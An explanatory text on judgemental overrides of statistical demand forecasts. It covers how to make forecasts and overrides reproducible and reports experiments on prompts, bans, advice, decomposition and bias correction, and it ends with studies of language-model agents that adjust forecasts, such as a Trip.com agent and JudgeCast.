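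A finding has to be reproducible before anyone can replicate it, because researchers need to know the method to apply it to new data. But a reproducible finding may still fail on new data. Boylan and colleagues cite a review of forecasting papers published between 1996 and 2008, in which only 8.4% were replications. These replications did not support the findings of about a fifth of the original papers. Studies of overrides have repeatedly found that downward changes do better than upward ones, but they have not consistently found that overrides help overall.

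### Sales data change after the forecast

The system forecast of 600 units in the running example depended on last month's sales of 640. Suppose customers later return 30 of those units and the company overwrites the 640 with 610. Rerunning the same model with the same α then gives 590 + 0.2 × (610 − 590), or 594 units, instead of the original 600.

Old data can disappear too. Fildes and Goodwin came across forecasting software whose active database went back only three years. A company with such a database could not rerun a two-year-old forecast with all the original data unless it had kept a copy elsewhere.

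The remedy is to save a dated copy of the sales history each time the company forecasts. For 10,000 SKUs with three years of monthly sales, monthly copies come to about 4.3 million numbers a year, which a modern computer can easily store. Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *Reproducibility in the International Journal of Forecasting*, advises researchers to include intermediate datasets as well, meaning the data after cleaning but before the final analysis. Companies need these too, because if an analyst replaced an unusual month with a more typical value, the forecast can't be reproduced from the original sales figures alone.

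### Different programs, different answers

Two programs may choose different models even when given identical data. For INFORMS's *Software Survey* (2012), Jack Yurkiewicz gave several packages the monthly takings of US cinemas from 2000 to 2011. Forecast Pro recommended exponential smoothing with a trend and a seasonal pattern, while SPSS and Statgraphics recommended different ARIMA models. When Yurkiewicz told Forecast Pro to use an ARIMA model, it chose a third. Each program considers its own list of models and has its own rules for choosing between them, so these differences don't imply an error in any of the programs.

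It is more worrying when programs give different results for the same model. *Adventures with ARIMA software* (1994) found that the results of fitting ARIMA models could depend substantially on the choice of package. Yalta and Jenal (2009), in *On the importance of verifying forecasting results*, likewise found considerable discrepancies between implementations of ARIMA. They also describe a plausible-looking forecast that was wrong because of several flaws in XLSTAT, an Excel add-in. They discovered this only by checking the calculation by hand.

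A company is unlikely to make such a check for every SKU. In *Forecasting software*, Küsters, McCullough and Bell distinguish research software, which people often use on a few series at a time, from the forecasting modules in planning systems, which are often partly automated because they handle so many series. A plausible but wrong forecast could easily go unnoticed among thousands of others.

These tests are old, and vendors may have corrected the particular faults since. But one cause of disagreement is not a fault at all. Exponential smoothing needs a starting level, and programs can reasonably choose it in different ways. Suppose one program starts from the first month's sales, 500 units, and another from the first year's average, 600. If both use the same α, the gap between their forecasts after m months is

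100 × (1 − α)ᵐ

With an α of 0.2, the gap is 7 units after a year and less than 1 after two years, but with an α of 0.05 it is still 29 units after two years. The choice therefore matters most when the history is short or α is low.

Programs can also find different values of α, because a search for the best one can stop at a local minimum, a value that is better than nearby values but not the best overall. Boylan and colleagues found that Excel's Solver tool stopped at a local minimum for one of their series. McCullough and Wilson reported in 2005 that Solver could stop at a point that was not a solution and present it as one. According to INFORMS (2018), practitioners name Excel more often than any other package in surveys, but its statistical features have weaknesses.

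A new version of the same program can also change the forecast. After Forecast Pro added machine learning, its automatic procedure had another kind of model to choose from, so it could choose differently for the same sales history. Besides the name of the method, such as "exponential smoothing", a company should therefore record the program's exact version, the settings, the chosen model, the fitted parameters and the starting values. If the method uses random numbers, the company also needs the seed, which determines the random sequence.

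### An attempt to reproduce a prize-winning paper

Boylan and colleagues tested how much detail is enough by trying to reproduce a 2003 paper by Miller and Williams, which had won an award from the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Random variation can make seasonal factors (also called seasonal indices) too extreme, so Miller and Williams tested two formulas, James-Stein and Lemon-Krutchkoff, that move them closer to 1. They compared the resulting forecasts with those from unadjusted factors on 55 monthly series from M1, the first M competition.

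Two teams of forecasting experts tried to reproduce the results of a paper by Miller and Williams, one in MATLAB and the other in Excel. They had to make choices that the paper did not specify. For example, Miller and Williams used skewness, a measure of how lopsided a set of numbers is, to decide which formula suited each series, but skewness has several definitions. The same 12 seasonal factors of a monthly series can have a skewness of 1.00 by MATLAB's definition, 1.15 by Excel's and 0.88 by the one Miller and Williams used. In their first attempts, the teams put 34 and 36 series in the largest group. With Miller and Williams's definition, both got 30, but the paper had reported 31.

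Another choice was whether to update the forecasts as each month of the test period passed, which the MATLAB team did at first. When it stopped, and also changed how it selected models and how it started its search for parameters, its average error for forecasts 18 months ahead rose from 10.9% to 13.0%. These forecasts used the unadjusted factors, so the formulas under test did not cause the increase.

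The teams eventually got similar results. Of 60 average errors, 23 still differed slightly because MATLAB and Excel had found different smoothing parameters, and these differences disappeared when both used the same ones. The agreement is weaker evidence of reproducibility because the teams had exchanged notes and the MATLAB team had adopted several of the other team's assumptions.

Neither team could reproduce the published figures, even with Miller and Williams's help. The teams confirmed that the Lemon-Krutchkoff formula improved the forecasts on average, but not that the James-Stein formula did. Their results also did not support the paper's rules for choosing between methods. This is only one paper, but Boylan and colleagues considered its documentation typical of forecasting research.

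Simpler methods can be just as hard to reproduce. In *Reproduction of Forecasting Methods in the M Competitions*, Boylan, Babai and colleagues (2016) tried to obtain M1's published results for some of its simplest methods. Even for the naive forecast, the median error on past data depended on how they calculated it. It was 5.9% if they took the median of all the errors at once, but 5.4% if they took the median for each series and then the median of those. For simple exponential smoothing 12 months ahead, the published MAPE was 17.5%. The equation in the M1 paper gave 16.6%, while the usual version, which forecasts the same number for every future month, gave 17.5%. The usual version was also closer at most other horizons, so the organisers may not have used the equation they printed.

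The same forecasts can get different scores when different people calculate them. Rob Hyndman scored the forecasts that entrants had submitted to the M3 competition, and his results differ from the published ones for reasons he does not know. A company that reports forecast value added should therefore save the formula and the list of SKUs and periods covered along with the result.

### What the M4 competition required

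The organisers of M4 wanted to avoid these problems. In a post on the *Foresight* website, Spyros Makridakis, who launched the competition, announced that most methods would be fully reproducible in the sense defined by Boylan and colleagues. According to R-bloggers' *M4 Forecasting Competition update* (2017), most competitors would have to post their code publicly on GitHub. The University of Nicosia's *Machine Learning vs. Statistical Methods A Key Focus* reports that €2,000 of the more than €25,000 in prize money was for the best reproducible method.

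The M4 competition required code from "most" competitors, which left room for exceptions. This matters for commercial software because a vendor that publishes its source code gives away much of its product. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) report in *The M4 competition* that most participants submitted their code and that the organisers reproduced most of the results. Mcompetitions' *M4-methods*, the public collection of that code, confirms that some participants did not share theirs.

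M4 provided the means to reproduce most of its submissions, but not all. *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) therefore goes somewhat too far when it contrasts M4 with science's replication crisis on the grounds that M4's submissions can be reproduced. Anyone can still recalculate an entry's score without its code, because the collection includes the forecasts from all 49 valid entries. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020), which presents a free forecasting toolbox, describes its own check of the published M4 results as the first.

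Darin and Stellwagen produced the entry that won the weekly category by generating automatic forecasts in Forecast Pro and then revising them manually. Someone with the right version of the program could presumably recreate the automatic forecasts, but they would also need a list of every manual revision to recreate the entry.

Rules on sharing code seem to work when reviewers can get everything they need. For *Reproducibility in Management Science* (Fišar, Greiner and colleagues, 2023), more than 700 reviewers checked nearly 500 articles from the journal *Management Science*. Excluding articles for which they could not get the necessary data, hardware or software, they largely reproduced the results of more than 95% of those published under the journal's 2019 disclosure policy. Data and software are often hard to get for studies of real overrides, because companies' sales records are usually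 confidential and commercial programs need a licence.

### What a closed program can offer

A company should be able to reproduce a system forecast without the source code if it keeps the software version, data and settings fixed. Forecast Pro also helps by saving the analyst's custom models, archiving old forecasts and listing overrides with any comments.

Open-source code can be less stable if nobody controls the versions. Rostami-Tabar warns that moving from Python 3.9 to Python 3.12 can change how a package behaves. A company with one well-maintained commercial program may be able to repeat its forecasts more easily than one that relies on scripts a former employee wrote.

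However, if the company cancels its licence or can no longer install the old version, it may be unable to rerun its old forecasts. The Ecological Forecasting Initiative's *Reproducible Forecasting Workflows* focuses on open-source tools so that reproducing a forecast does not depend on access to particular software.

Repeating a calculation also does not show that it is correct, since a program with a bug will give the same wrong number every time. Boylan and colleagues point out that rerunning published code can miss errors that writing new code would reveal. They recommend publishing a flowchart of each method along with the code. A vendor could publish a detailed flowchart and still keep its code secret. Forecast Pro's manual partly does this, but omits the rules that help to choose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA. A user can check a single forecast by recalculating it elsewhere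 with the same model and parameters, but cannot fully check why the program chose that model.

### How much people differ

Model tuning and overrides make a forecast harder to reproduce, even with the same software, because different people make different choices. Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2006), in *The process of using a forecasting support system*, gave 32 management students the same program and the same 20 artificial sales histories, and recorded every keystroke and mouse action. For each product, the students could pick from ten forecasting methods or let the program find the one that best fitted past sales. They could then override the result. None of them had any other information about the products.

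The students reported similar familiarity with statistical methods, but they worked very differently. Some looked at one method per product, others at five or more. They used the program's automatic choice for fewer than 10% of their final forecasts. Goodwin and colleagues sorted all but one of the students into three groups by how they worked:

| Group | Share of students | Methods tried per product | Forecasts overridden, out of 20 | Average size of override | MAPE |
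|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | 55% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| Sceptics | 29% | 1.8 | 9.3 | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Searchers | 16% | 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.9% | 8.5% |

The number and size of overrides helped define the groups, so differences in them are expected. Forecast errors did not help define the groups, and they suggest that the differences in approach affected accuracy. If a company replaced a planner who works like an exemplar with one who works like a sceptic, it would go from overriding 7% of its forecasts to almost half, with no change in its software or products.

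Individual students were more consistent. The number of overrides a student made on the first ten products correlated at 0.78 with the number on the last ten. The correlation for the average size of the overrides was only 0.42. How often people intervene therefore seems to be a fairly stable habit, but how much they change the forecast is harder to predict.

No student forecast the same product twice, so this is not quite a test of repeatability. A company could run one cheaply. A few months after a review, it could give the planner and a colleague some of the old cases, choosing ones the planner is unlikely to remember. Both would see the original data and news, but not the product names or the earlier answer. If the planner first raised the forecast from 600 to 650 and now chooses 640, while the colleague stays at 600, most of the override depends on who does the review.

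When an analyst tunes a model, the company can save every changed setting, the event codes and the forecast that the automatic settings would have produced. A colleague can then rerun the model exactly, even if they disagree with the analyst's choices. They can't rerun an override unless the planner writes down how they arrived at the number.

### Why companies lack good records

In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for their overrides, but none of the four companies that the researchers observed collected this information effectively. The two groups are different, and the survey's respondents may have had better habits than most. But a company can also truthfully say that it records reasons if its planners type "promotion" into a comment box, which is not enough for anyone else to work out why the override was 50 units and not 20.

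Keeping good records of overrides takes time. The retailer in the four-company study overrode about 8% of its 26,000 weekly forecasts. If each record took one minute, its four forecasters would together spend about 35 hours a week on them. The software should therefore fill in the details it already has, such as the version, the model and the time of the change, so that the planner enters only the reason, the evidence and the calculation. If a language model makes the override, the company should also save the model's version and instructions.

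### One complete override record

The record below uses the same SKU as before, with a system forecast of 600 units and an override of 50. The reason for the override and the other details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and period | SKU 1047, all customers, November 2026 |
| Sales data | History to 31 October, saved on 2 November; October sales of 640 still provisional |
| Software | Program name, exact version and a saved settings file |
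| Model | Simple exponential smoothing, α = 0.2, previous forecast 590, no event codes |
| System forecast | 600 units |
| Override | +50 units, entered by planner A on 3 November at 14:20 |
| Final forecast | 650 units |
| Meaning of the forecast | Expected sales, with no safety margin |
| Reason | One retailer plans a two-week promotion from 16 November |
| Evidence | Retailer's email of 29 October, saved with the record |
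| Calculation | The last three similar promotions added 42, 48 and 60 units, an average of 50 |
| Check for double counting | The model has no code for this promotion, and no one else has adjusted for it |
| Time spent | 6 minutes |
| Actual sales, added in December | 580 units |
| Error | System forecast 20 units too high, final forecast 70 units too high |
| Explanation, added in December | The retailer cancelled the promotion on 10 November |

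With this record, a colleague can recalculate both the 600 and the 650, and can question the planner's judgement, for example by arguing that one of the three earlier promotions was not similar. Without the last entry, the company might conclude that the planner had overestimated the effect of promotions, even though the cancelled promotion accounts for 50 of the 70 units of error.

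## Ways to keep useful overrides and remove harmful ones

A planner who has to fill in a record like the one for SKU 1047 may notice, before saving the override, that there is no good reason for it. The planner still makes every decision. Other methods leave the planner less control. Software can advise against some changes or, at the far end of the range, a language model can make the override itself.

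### Asking for a reason

In 2000, Goodwin tested three changes to the screen for adjusting forecasts, according to *Forecasting*. One version kept the system forecast unless people asked to change it. Another asked for the size of the change instead of a new forecast, and a third required an explanation. Keeping the system forecast by default and requiring an explanation both led people to accept it more often, which made the forecasts more accurate, but asking for the size of the change did not.

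Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011) also report in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* that requiring a reason reduced unnecessary changes without discouraging useful ones. This is an attractive first step because it costs little and blocks no overrides. The effect may fade in a company, where planners who see the same box hundreds of times a month may start pasting in a stock phrase. The company can check whether the stated reasons are still informative by calculating forecast value added separately for each type. If overrides marked "customer order" reduce the error and those marked "market feeling" increase it, the company can discourage overrides based on market feeling.

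### Advice and bans

Goodwin and colleagues then compared two stronger measures, advice and a ban on small changes. The case for a ban was good because overrides at a pharmaceutical company they had studied improved only 51.3% of the forecasts, and half of the improvements were smaller than 0.37%.

The 130 participants, students at an Australian university, each forecast one product for 41 months. They started with a forecast from Forecast Pro's expert selection that did not account for promotions. Nine months had a promotion, and for these the participants saw the estimated effects of similar past promotions. For seven other months they saw only rumours and managers' hunches, and for the remaining 25 they saw no news.

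One group could change the forecasts freely. For a second group, the program blocked small changes. The threshold was 31 units for products with little random variation and 51 for those with a lot, because a change of 40 units means more when sales are usually steady. A third group received advice, which they could reject by pressing a button. If they tried to change a forecast in a month without a promotion, the program warned that this would probably reduce accuracy. If they left the forecast for a promotional month unchanged, it suggested a change.

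The shares in the table are calculated from the decisions that Goodwin and colleagues report for each group. The errors are MAPEs measured against underlying demand, which excludes random variation.

| | No help | Ban on small changes | Advice | System forecast unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share changed, no news | 21% | 15% | 16% | 0% |
| Share changed, rumour | 51% | 39% | 39% | 0% |
| Share changed, promotion | 76% | 61% | 88% | 0% |
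| Average size of a change | 23% | 31% | 17% | – |
| Error, no news | 22.9% | 24.7% | 22.8% | 19.6% |
| Error, rumour | 26.3% | 33.5% | 25.4% | 22.4% |
| Error, promotion | 22.7% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 30.2% |
| Error, all months | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% | 22.4% |

Banning small changes made the forecasts worse. When the program blocked a small change in a month with a rumour, students made a larger one two-thirds of the time, and 79% of these larger changes reduced accuracy. The ban also discouraged students from adjusting for promotions, which were the only events they had useful information about.

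Advice improved students' decisions about when to intervene, but they still rejected more than three-quarters of the warnings against a change. Their overall error was the same as the unaided group's. Measured against actual demand, including the random part, the advised group had a lower error than the unaided group (22.4% against 25.1%), but no lower than the untouched forecasts (22.3%). Students also thought company forecasters would find the version with advice less acceptable than the version with the ban (2.85 against 3.35 out of 5). Goodwin and colleagues suggest that people may resent a challenge to a decision they have already made, so the advice might work better if it came before the decision.

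Another option is to allow overrides only for specific events. If students had left the 32 months without a promotion alone and handled the promotional months as well as the unaided group did, their average error would have been about 20.8%, lower than in any column of the table. Software could open the override field only when a promotion, a confirmed order or another specific event is on record. Because the rule would not depend on the size of the override, planners could not get round it by making a larger change. They could still invent events, and the rule would block useful changes if the marketing department forgot to enter a promotion. Goodwin and colleagues did not test this rule.

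### Using similar promotions from the past

A planner with a good reason to override must still decide how much to add. *A Psychological Approach to Decision Support Systems* found that forecasters often recall a similar situation and adjust its outcome slightly, which works reasonably well. Software can help them recall past cases, since a planner may remember only the most spectacular promotions.

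In *Providing support for the use of analogies in demand forecasting tasks*, Lee, Goodwin and colleagues (2007) explored giving users a database of past events to consult when estimating the effect of a coming one. *Applying case-based reasoning to forecasting retail sales* describes a system that automatically selects the past promotions most similar to the planned one, then adjusts the sales of each for the remaining differences. The aim was to let every buyer at a retailer forecast as accurately as the best one.

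Suppose the three most similar past promotions added 42, 48 and 60 units, but the third lasted three weeks and the planned one will last two. Scaling the 60 down to 40 for two weeks gives an average of 43 units, so a system forecast of 600 becomes 643. The planner still decides which promotions count as similar, and may be tempted to pick the most successful ones.

In the experiment with the 130 students, estimates of past effects correlated at 0.74 with the actual effects. With these estimates on the screen, the unaided group reduced the error in promotional months from 30.2% to 22.7%. However, *Use and misuse of information* (2016) presents a theoretical argument that news of little or unknown value will distract forecasters from the average effect of past promotions. Showing the average alone may therefore work better than showing it next to a salesperson's enthusiastic comment.

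### Showing how the program reached its forecast

Planners may also count an effect twice because they cannot see that the system forecast already includes it. Feddersen tested whether showing the parts of the forecast helps, using Prophet, a free program that adds up a general sales level, yearly and weekly patterns, and the effects of events. One forecast for Memorial Day consisted of a level of 72 units, minus 28 for the time of year, minus 17 because the day is a Monday, plus 43 for the holiday, or about 70 in total. A planner who sees the 43 units for the holiday has no reason to add its effect again.

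After exclusions, 230 people recruited online each reviewed 14-day forecasts for three Walmart food products. They could earn up to $1 per product for improving on the program's forecast. One group saw only the forecast, another also saw its parts, and a third could redraw the sales level and the yearly and weekly patterns. The error in the table is the average miss after changes divided by the average miss of the original forecast, so a figure above 1 means people made the forecasts worse.

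| Version | Share of forecasts changed | Average error ratio | Standard deviation of the ratio | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts hidden | 86% | 1.07 | 0.36 | 5.13 |
| Parts visible | 78% | 1.05 | 0.22 | 4.74 |
| Parts visible and adjustable | 62% | 1.08 | 0.44 | 4.31 |

People who could see the parts of the forecast made smaller changes in total, and their errors varied least. Those who could redraw the parts changed fewer forecasts, but some of their changes were extreme. Four of the five largest sets of changes came from this group redrawing the parts. Dragging the effect for Mondays moves every Monday in the forecast, so one careless movement can make the forecast much worse on many days.

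The differences in average accuracy were not statistically significant, so the experiment supports showing the parts of a forecast mainly as a way to avoid very bad overrides. The conditions were also difficult, because participants had no information that the program lacked and the bonus rewarded improvements without penalizing mistakes. Many people in the two groups that saw the parts said they would have liked more time or explanation. Planners might do better with training and real product news. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) cites a case study by Vössing and colleagues in which listing the factors behind a forecast led to better overrides.

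A company can safely start by showing planners the parts of the forecast and letting only trained analysts use the controls. Planners' satisfaction is a poor measure of whether the change worked, since the people who saw the least were the most satisfied.

### Filtering out overrides that will probably fail

Past results can help a company predict which overrides are worth keeping. In a 2018 thesis at MIT, Jeffrey Baker built a filter that classifies each proposed override as likely or unlikely to help. The company calculates the forecast value added for every past override and sets the minimum that counts as useful.

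One group of inputs compares the size of the override with the product's random variation. The program removes the trend and seasonal pattern from past demand, measures the variation that remains, and divides the override by it. An override of 50 units scores 1.25 if the remaining variation is 40 units and 0.25 if it is 200. Baker measured the variation in three ways because a few extreme months strongly affect the standard deviation but have less effect on the other two measures.

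The other inputs indicate how much the system forecast could improve. They include three measures of its past percentage error and a test of whether its errors follow a pattern that the model missed. Baker used these inputs in several classification methods, including decision trees and logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an override will reach the threshold.

At a sporting goods retailer, the filter was right about 80% of the time. Overrides were more likely to help when the system forecast had been inaccurate, when the change was large compared with random variation, and when it lowered the forecast. The test for a pattern in past errors added nothing significant.

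The value of a filter with 80% accuracy depends on how many overrides were useful to begin with. If 75% of them missed the threshold, a filter that rejected everything would be right 75% of the time. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much error each override adds or removes. Suppose 55 of 100 overrides each remove 30 units of error and the other 45 each add 30, for a net gain of 300 units. A filter that correctly classifies 80% of each group keeps 44 good overrides and 9 bad ones, which raises the gain to 1,050 units. Overrides for confirmed orders should bypass the filter, because wrongly rejecting a large one can outweigh this benefit. If one of the 11 rejected good overrides would have removed 1,000 units of error, the gain would be 1,270 units without the filter and still 1,050 with it.

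Baker proposes using the filter to flag doubtful overrides for discussion, which is safer than blocking them. If the filter blocked overrides, planners who learned that large changes pass more easily may make theirs larger, as the students did. A company would also have to retrain the filter when it changes its forecasting model, since overrides that corrected the old model's mistakes may no longer help.

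A simpler filter is to compare the system forecast with a more basic one. Goodwin and colleagues cite a study by Willemain which found that changes are likely to help when a naive forecast outperforms the more sophisticated one. Feddersen's results are consistent with this. On average, people improved forecasts only for products where Prophet had done worse than simple exponential smoothing, and made them much worse only where Prophet had done clearly better. A company can use such a comparison to choose which SKUs its planners review, or which models to replace.

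### Averaging the model and the manager

Averaging gives the planner's number a fixed weight, whatever the reason behind it. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch combined the models' forecasts with the managers', and the combination beat both in all five cases. On average, it explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two alone, a relative gain of 16%. These figures imply that the better one explained about 56% and the combination about 65%. For a company with exactly these averages, using the combination instead of the better forecast would reduce root mean square error by about 11%.

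Blattberg and Hoch examined a simple rule that gives the model's forecast and the manager's forecast a weight of 50% each. The table applies this rule to a system forecast of 600 units and a planner's forecast of 650 units, for three possible sales figures.

| Actual sales | Miss of system forecast | Miss of planner's forecast | Miss of the average, 625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 20 | 70 | 45 |
| 620 | 20 | 30 | 5 |
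| 690 | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| Total | 130 | 140 | 115 |

Averaging the system's forecast with the planner's produces an error smaller than the mean of their two errors only when sales fall between the forecasts. In other months, the average's error is halfway between theirs. Averaging therefore works best when the model and the planner make different mistakes, which is more likely if the planner forecasts before seeing the system's number. In Foresight's *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?*, the psychologist Nigel Harvey also advises calculating the average instead of deciding each time how much weight to give each forecast.

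If the planner starts from the system forecast, averaging the two forecasts halves every override. Halving improves the forecast if the override was in the wrong direction or more than a third larger than it should have been. At the three British manufacturers, about a third of upward overrides went in the wrong direction, so halving would have improved at least those forecasts. But nearly half of the downward overrides were too small, and halving would have made those forecasts worse. This suggests halving only upward overrides, though a company should test the rule on its own records first.

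Equal weights fail when the planner knows something for certain, such as the extra order in the earlier example. The company can avoid this by adding confirmed orders separately and averaging only the forecasts of the remaining demand.

### Correcting a planner's past bias

If a planner regularly forecasts too high, the company can estimate the bias from past results and remove it. Theil's method does this with a regression of actual sales on the planner's forecasts:

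corrected forecast = a + b × planner's forecast

Suppose the regression gives a = 40 and b = 0.9. The correction lowers a forecast of 650 units to 625 and raises a forecast of 300 to 310, because this planner's large forecasts have been too high and the small ones slightly too low.

How much a company can gain depends on how predictable the errors are. The bias test in the four-company study is the same regression in another form, with α equal to a and β equal to b − 1. By that test, a correction could have removed very little error at the pharmaceutical company and far more from the retailer's raised forecasts. The test is somewhat optimistic because it measures how well the regression fits past errors, not how well it corrects new ones. In their journal article on the four companies, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) developed models to remove such biases and discussed ways to improve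 the overrides themselves.

A correction can do harm if the planner changes. *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997) warns that Theil's method may correct for biases that no longer apply. If an optimistic planner leaves and a careful one takes over, the program will keep cutting forecasts that are now accurate. The article considers a version that gives more weight to recent results, so old habits gradually lose their influence. It adapts faster but relies on less data, and may correct for a few unlucky months as if they showed a bias.

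The apparent bias may also be deliberate. *Statistical correction of judgmental point forecasts and decisions* points out that when forecasting too low and forecasting too high have different costs, a number labelled a forecast is really a decision. Correcting the retailer's raised forecasts for bias would have removed the safety margin that its planners had apparently built in. Unless the company added a margin elsewhere, it would have run out of stock more often.

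Planners may also learn to work around the correction. Suppose the system forecast is 600 units, the planner wants 650, and the company halves all overrides. The planner can enter 700 and get 650. If the planner does this regularly, the next regression may reduce the weight of the overrides from a half to a quarter, and the planner will have to enter 800 to get 650. The entered forecasts then reflect the planner's expectations less and less. Scoring planners on the forecasts they enter, before any correction, would give them a reason not to exaggerate.

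### Moving the planner's knowledge into the model

Many overrides would be unnecessary if the model included the information behind them. Models of past promotions had lower errors than planners' final forecasts in several of the field studies. Once an analyst has coded the promotions, the planner only has to keep the promotion calendar up to date.

Planners' estimates can also be an input to the model. *Forecasting* describes a comparison between ordinary overrides and "integrative judgment", in which the model uses the judgemental information as another variable in producing a new forecast. Integrative judgment improved accuracy. In effect, past results determine how much weight the model gives the planner's estimates. If the estimates are useful for promotions but not for ordinary months, the model can weight them accordingly, which a single correction for all forecasts cannot do.

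Feddersen describes a related method by Marmier and Cheikhrouhou (2010). Experts sort events into types, such as temporary effects and changes in trend, and the method builds each type into the forecast differently. In a simple case, a two-week promotion would raise the forecast for two weeks, while a new competitor would lower it for every week from then on. The method gave significantly better forecasts than statistics alone. Planners still have to estimate the effects of events that have no sales history.

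### Language models as planners

A large language model can read a promotional plan or an email and turn it into a change to the forecast. *Human vs Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru, 2023) compared 123 people with five language models on retail sales forecasts. ChatGPT-4 and Bing were about as accurate as the people, while ChatGPT-3.5, Bard and Llama 2 were worse. Both people and models made larger errors during promotions. These models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

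Language models can also make the same mistakes as planners. In an ordering task, *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) found that language models tended to move their next order towards the latest demand. GPT-4o did so almost every time after a large error, and its changes were about the same size however large the error was. A company that replaces a planner with a language model therefore still needs to calculate forecast value added.

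One way to limit the risk is to have the language model supply the inputs and a formula do the calculation. In one version of the inventory experiment by Baek and colleagues, the language model estimated expected demand, its variability and the delivery time, and an ordinary stock formula then calculated the order. If recent deliveries had arrived late, for example, the model could enter a longer delivery time, and the formula would calculate how much extra stock was needed.

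### An agent that edits the forecast

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, by four researchers at the travel company Trip.com, describes an AI agent that does the planner's job from start to finish:

1. TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, produces the system forecast from past sales.
2. The program puts past sales, the system forecast and an editable copy of the forecast into one table. The agent can change only the copy.
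3. The agent looks up holidays, sales in the same period of earlier years, and lessons from its own past changes.
4. For each event, it writes a proposal with the dates, the direction and size of the effect, the evidence and a confidence score. If the system forecast already includes the event, it should propose no change.
5. It applies the proposal with a few permitted operations, such as multiplying a range of dates or replacing the values on particular days. The program rejects changes outside the forecast period and can reject duplicates.
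6. When the actual figures arrive, the program compares both forecasts with them and saves a lesson for next time.

If several events fall within the forecast period, a separate copy of the language model works on each, and the program then combines the copies' proposals.

For New Year 2026, the agent divided sales on 1 January 2025 (808) by sales on the next day, an ordinary working day (1,337), and got a ratio of about 0.60. The system forecast of 1,012 for 1 January 2026 showed no clear holiday effect, so the agent multiplied it by 0.60 and got about 607.

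The researchers tested the agent on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route from January 2024 to May 2026. They compared it with TimesFM alone and with Prophet, which had information about holidays. The table gives MAPEs for a 23-day forecast that included the Spring Festival and a 126-day forecast that included four holidays.

| Method | Spring Festival days in the 23-day forecast | Whole 23 days | Whole 126 days |
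|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM alone | 262.8% | 131.1% | 38.1% |
| Prophet | 156.0% | 82.7% | 27.3% |
| Agent | 32.8% | 22.3% | 18.9% |

The agent's gains during holidays were very large, but over the full 126 days its average error in rescaled ticket numbers was slightly larger than Prophet's (185.7 against 182.9). Its advantage over the full period therefore depends on the measure.

Most of the gain during the Spring Festival seems to have come from using last year's sales. TimesFM had no information about the holiday, and the agent replaced its forecast with the figures for the same festival days in 2025. A short script could do the same, but the comparison does not include one. The agent would be more valuable for events that no one has written a rule for, but the tests cover only holidays on a single route.

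The evidence that it learns from its mistakes is also limited. In a test over three ordinary weeks, access to saved lessons raised the error from 12.4% to 13.2% in the second week and lowered it from 8.0% to 5.2% in the third.

### JudgeCast

*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) addresses how to learn from a forecast error that has several possible causes. For example, if sales exceed the forecast during a promotion in a rainy week, the language model may have underestimated the effect of the promotion or overestimated the effect of the rain, and the error alone does not show which.

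JudgeCast starts with a forecast from Chronos-2, another pretrained forecasting model, which uses only past sales. A language model then rates the expected effect of each outside factor at each point in the forecast, on a five-step scale from strongly downward to strongly upward. After rating the effects, it chooses a number to add or subtract. It can use up to five similar past cases at both stages.

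Once the actual figures are known, the language model is given Chronos-2's error, but not its own original ratings, and writes four alternative sets of ratings. It turns all five sets into numbers, and the program selects the set that would have corrected the forecast best. Suppose Chronos-2's forecast was 80 units too low. If the original ratings would have raised it by 20 and an alternative set by 70, the program selects the alternative. It saves the case only if the selected change would have made the forecast more accurate.

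Kwon and colleagues tested JudgeCast, using GPT-5 mini as the language model, on electricity prices in five markets, Austrian electricity demand, and daily sales at ten stores of the retailer Rossmann. JudgeCast had the lowest errors on all seven datasets in the main comparison, which included ARIMA, Prophet, several neural networks and other methods that use language models. On average, its mean squared error was 16.7% lower and its average miss 6.5% lower than those of the best other method on each dataset.

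The Rossmann data come closest to a company's demand forecasts, and they show how much depends on what the program remembers.

| Version | Average miss, Rossmann sales |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2 alone | 1,311 |
| Language model changes the forecast directly, no saved cases | 1,249 |
| Language model rates each factor first, no saved cases | 1,386 |
| Same, with saved cases of its own successful changes | 1,632 |
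| Full JudgeCast, with reconstructed cases | 1,197 |

When the system remembered only its own successes, its adjusted forecasts were much worse than the unadjusted ones. Forecasts improved when it worked out afterwards which change would have been best. Human planners could try something similar by asking, after each large error, what they should have concluded from the information they had at the time.

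Chronos-2 can also use outside factors directly, but the main comparison leaves this version out. A separate test on two electricity markets includes it, with results as mean squared errors:

| Method | Nordic prices | German prices |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, past prices only | 25.1 | 224.2 |
| JudgeCast | 19.7 | 158.7 |
| Chronos-2 with outside factors | 15.9 | 73.2 |
| JudgeCast, one factor shifted by 12 hours | 21.5 | 186.0 |
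| Chronos-2 with outside factors, one shifted by 12 hours | 25.0 | 195.9 |

When the data were correct, giving the factors to the forecasting model worked much better than having a language model adjust its forecast afterwards. JudgeCast did better when one factor had the wrong timing, as a promotional calendar might if stores start their promotions late. It also helped modestly on three tasks where adding the factors had made Chronos-2 less accurate. The average error fell by 4.0% for orders at an online grocer's warehouses and by only 0.6% for individual Walmart products. A company should try adding promotions to its forecasting model before it pays for a language model to correct the output.

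Kwon and colleagues examined JudgeCast's failures on electricity prices in the eastern United States and found three main types. Sometimes JudgeCast moved the forecast in the wrong direction, mostly when the outside factors were only slightly unusual and similar past cases disagreed. Sometimes it changed a forecast that was already nearly right, because similar past cases had needed a correction. Sometimes the forecast was too low at first and too high later, or the reverse, but JudgeCast corrected it in only one direction.

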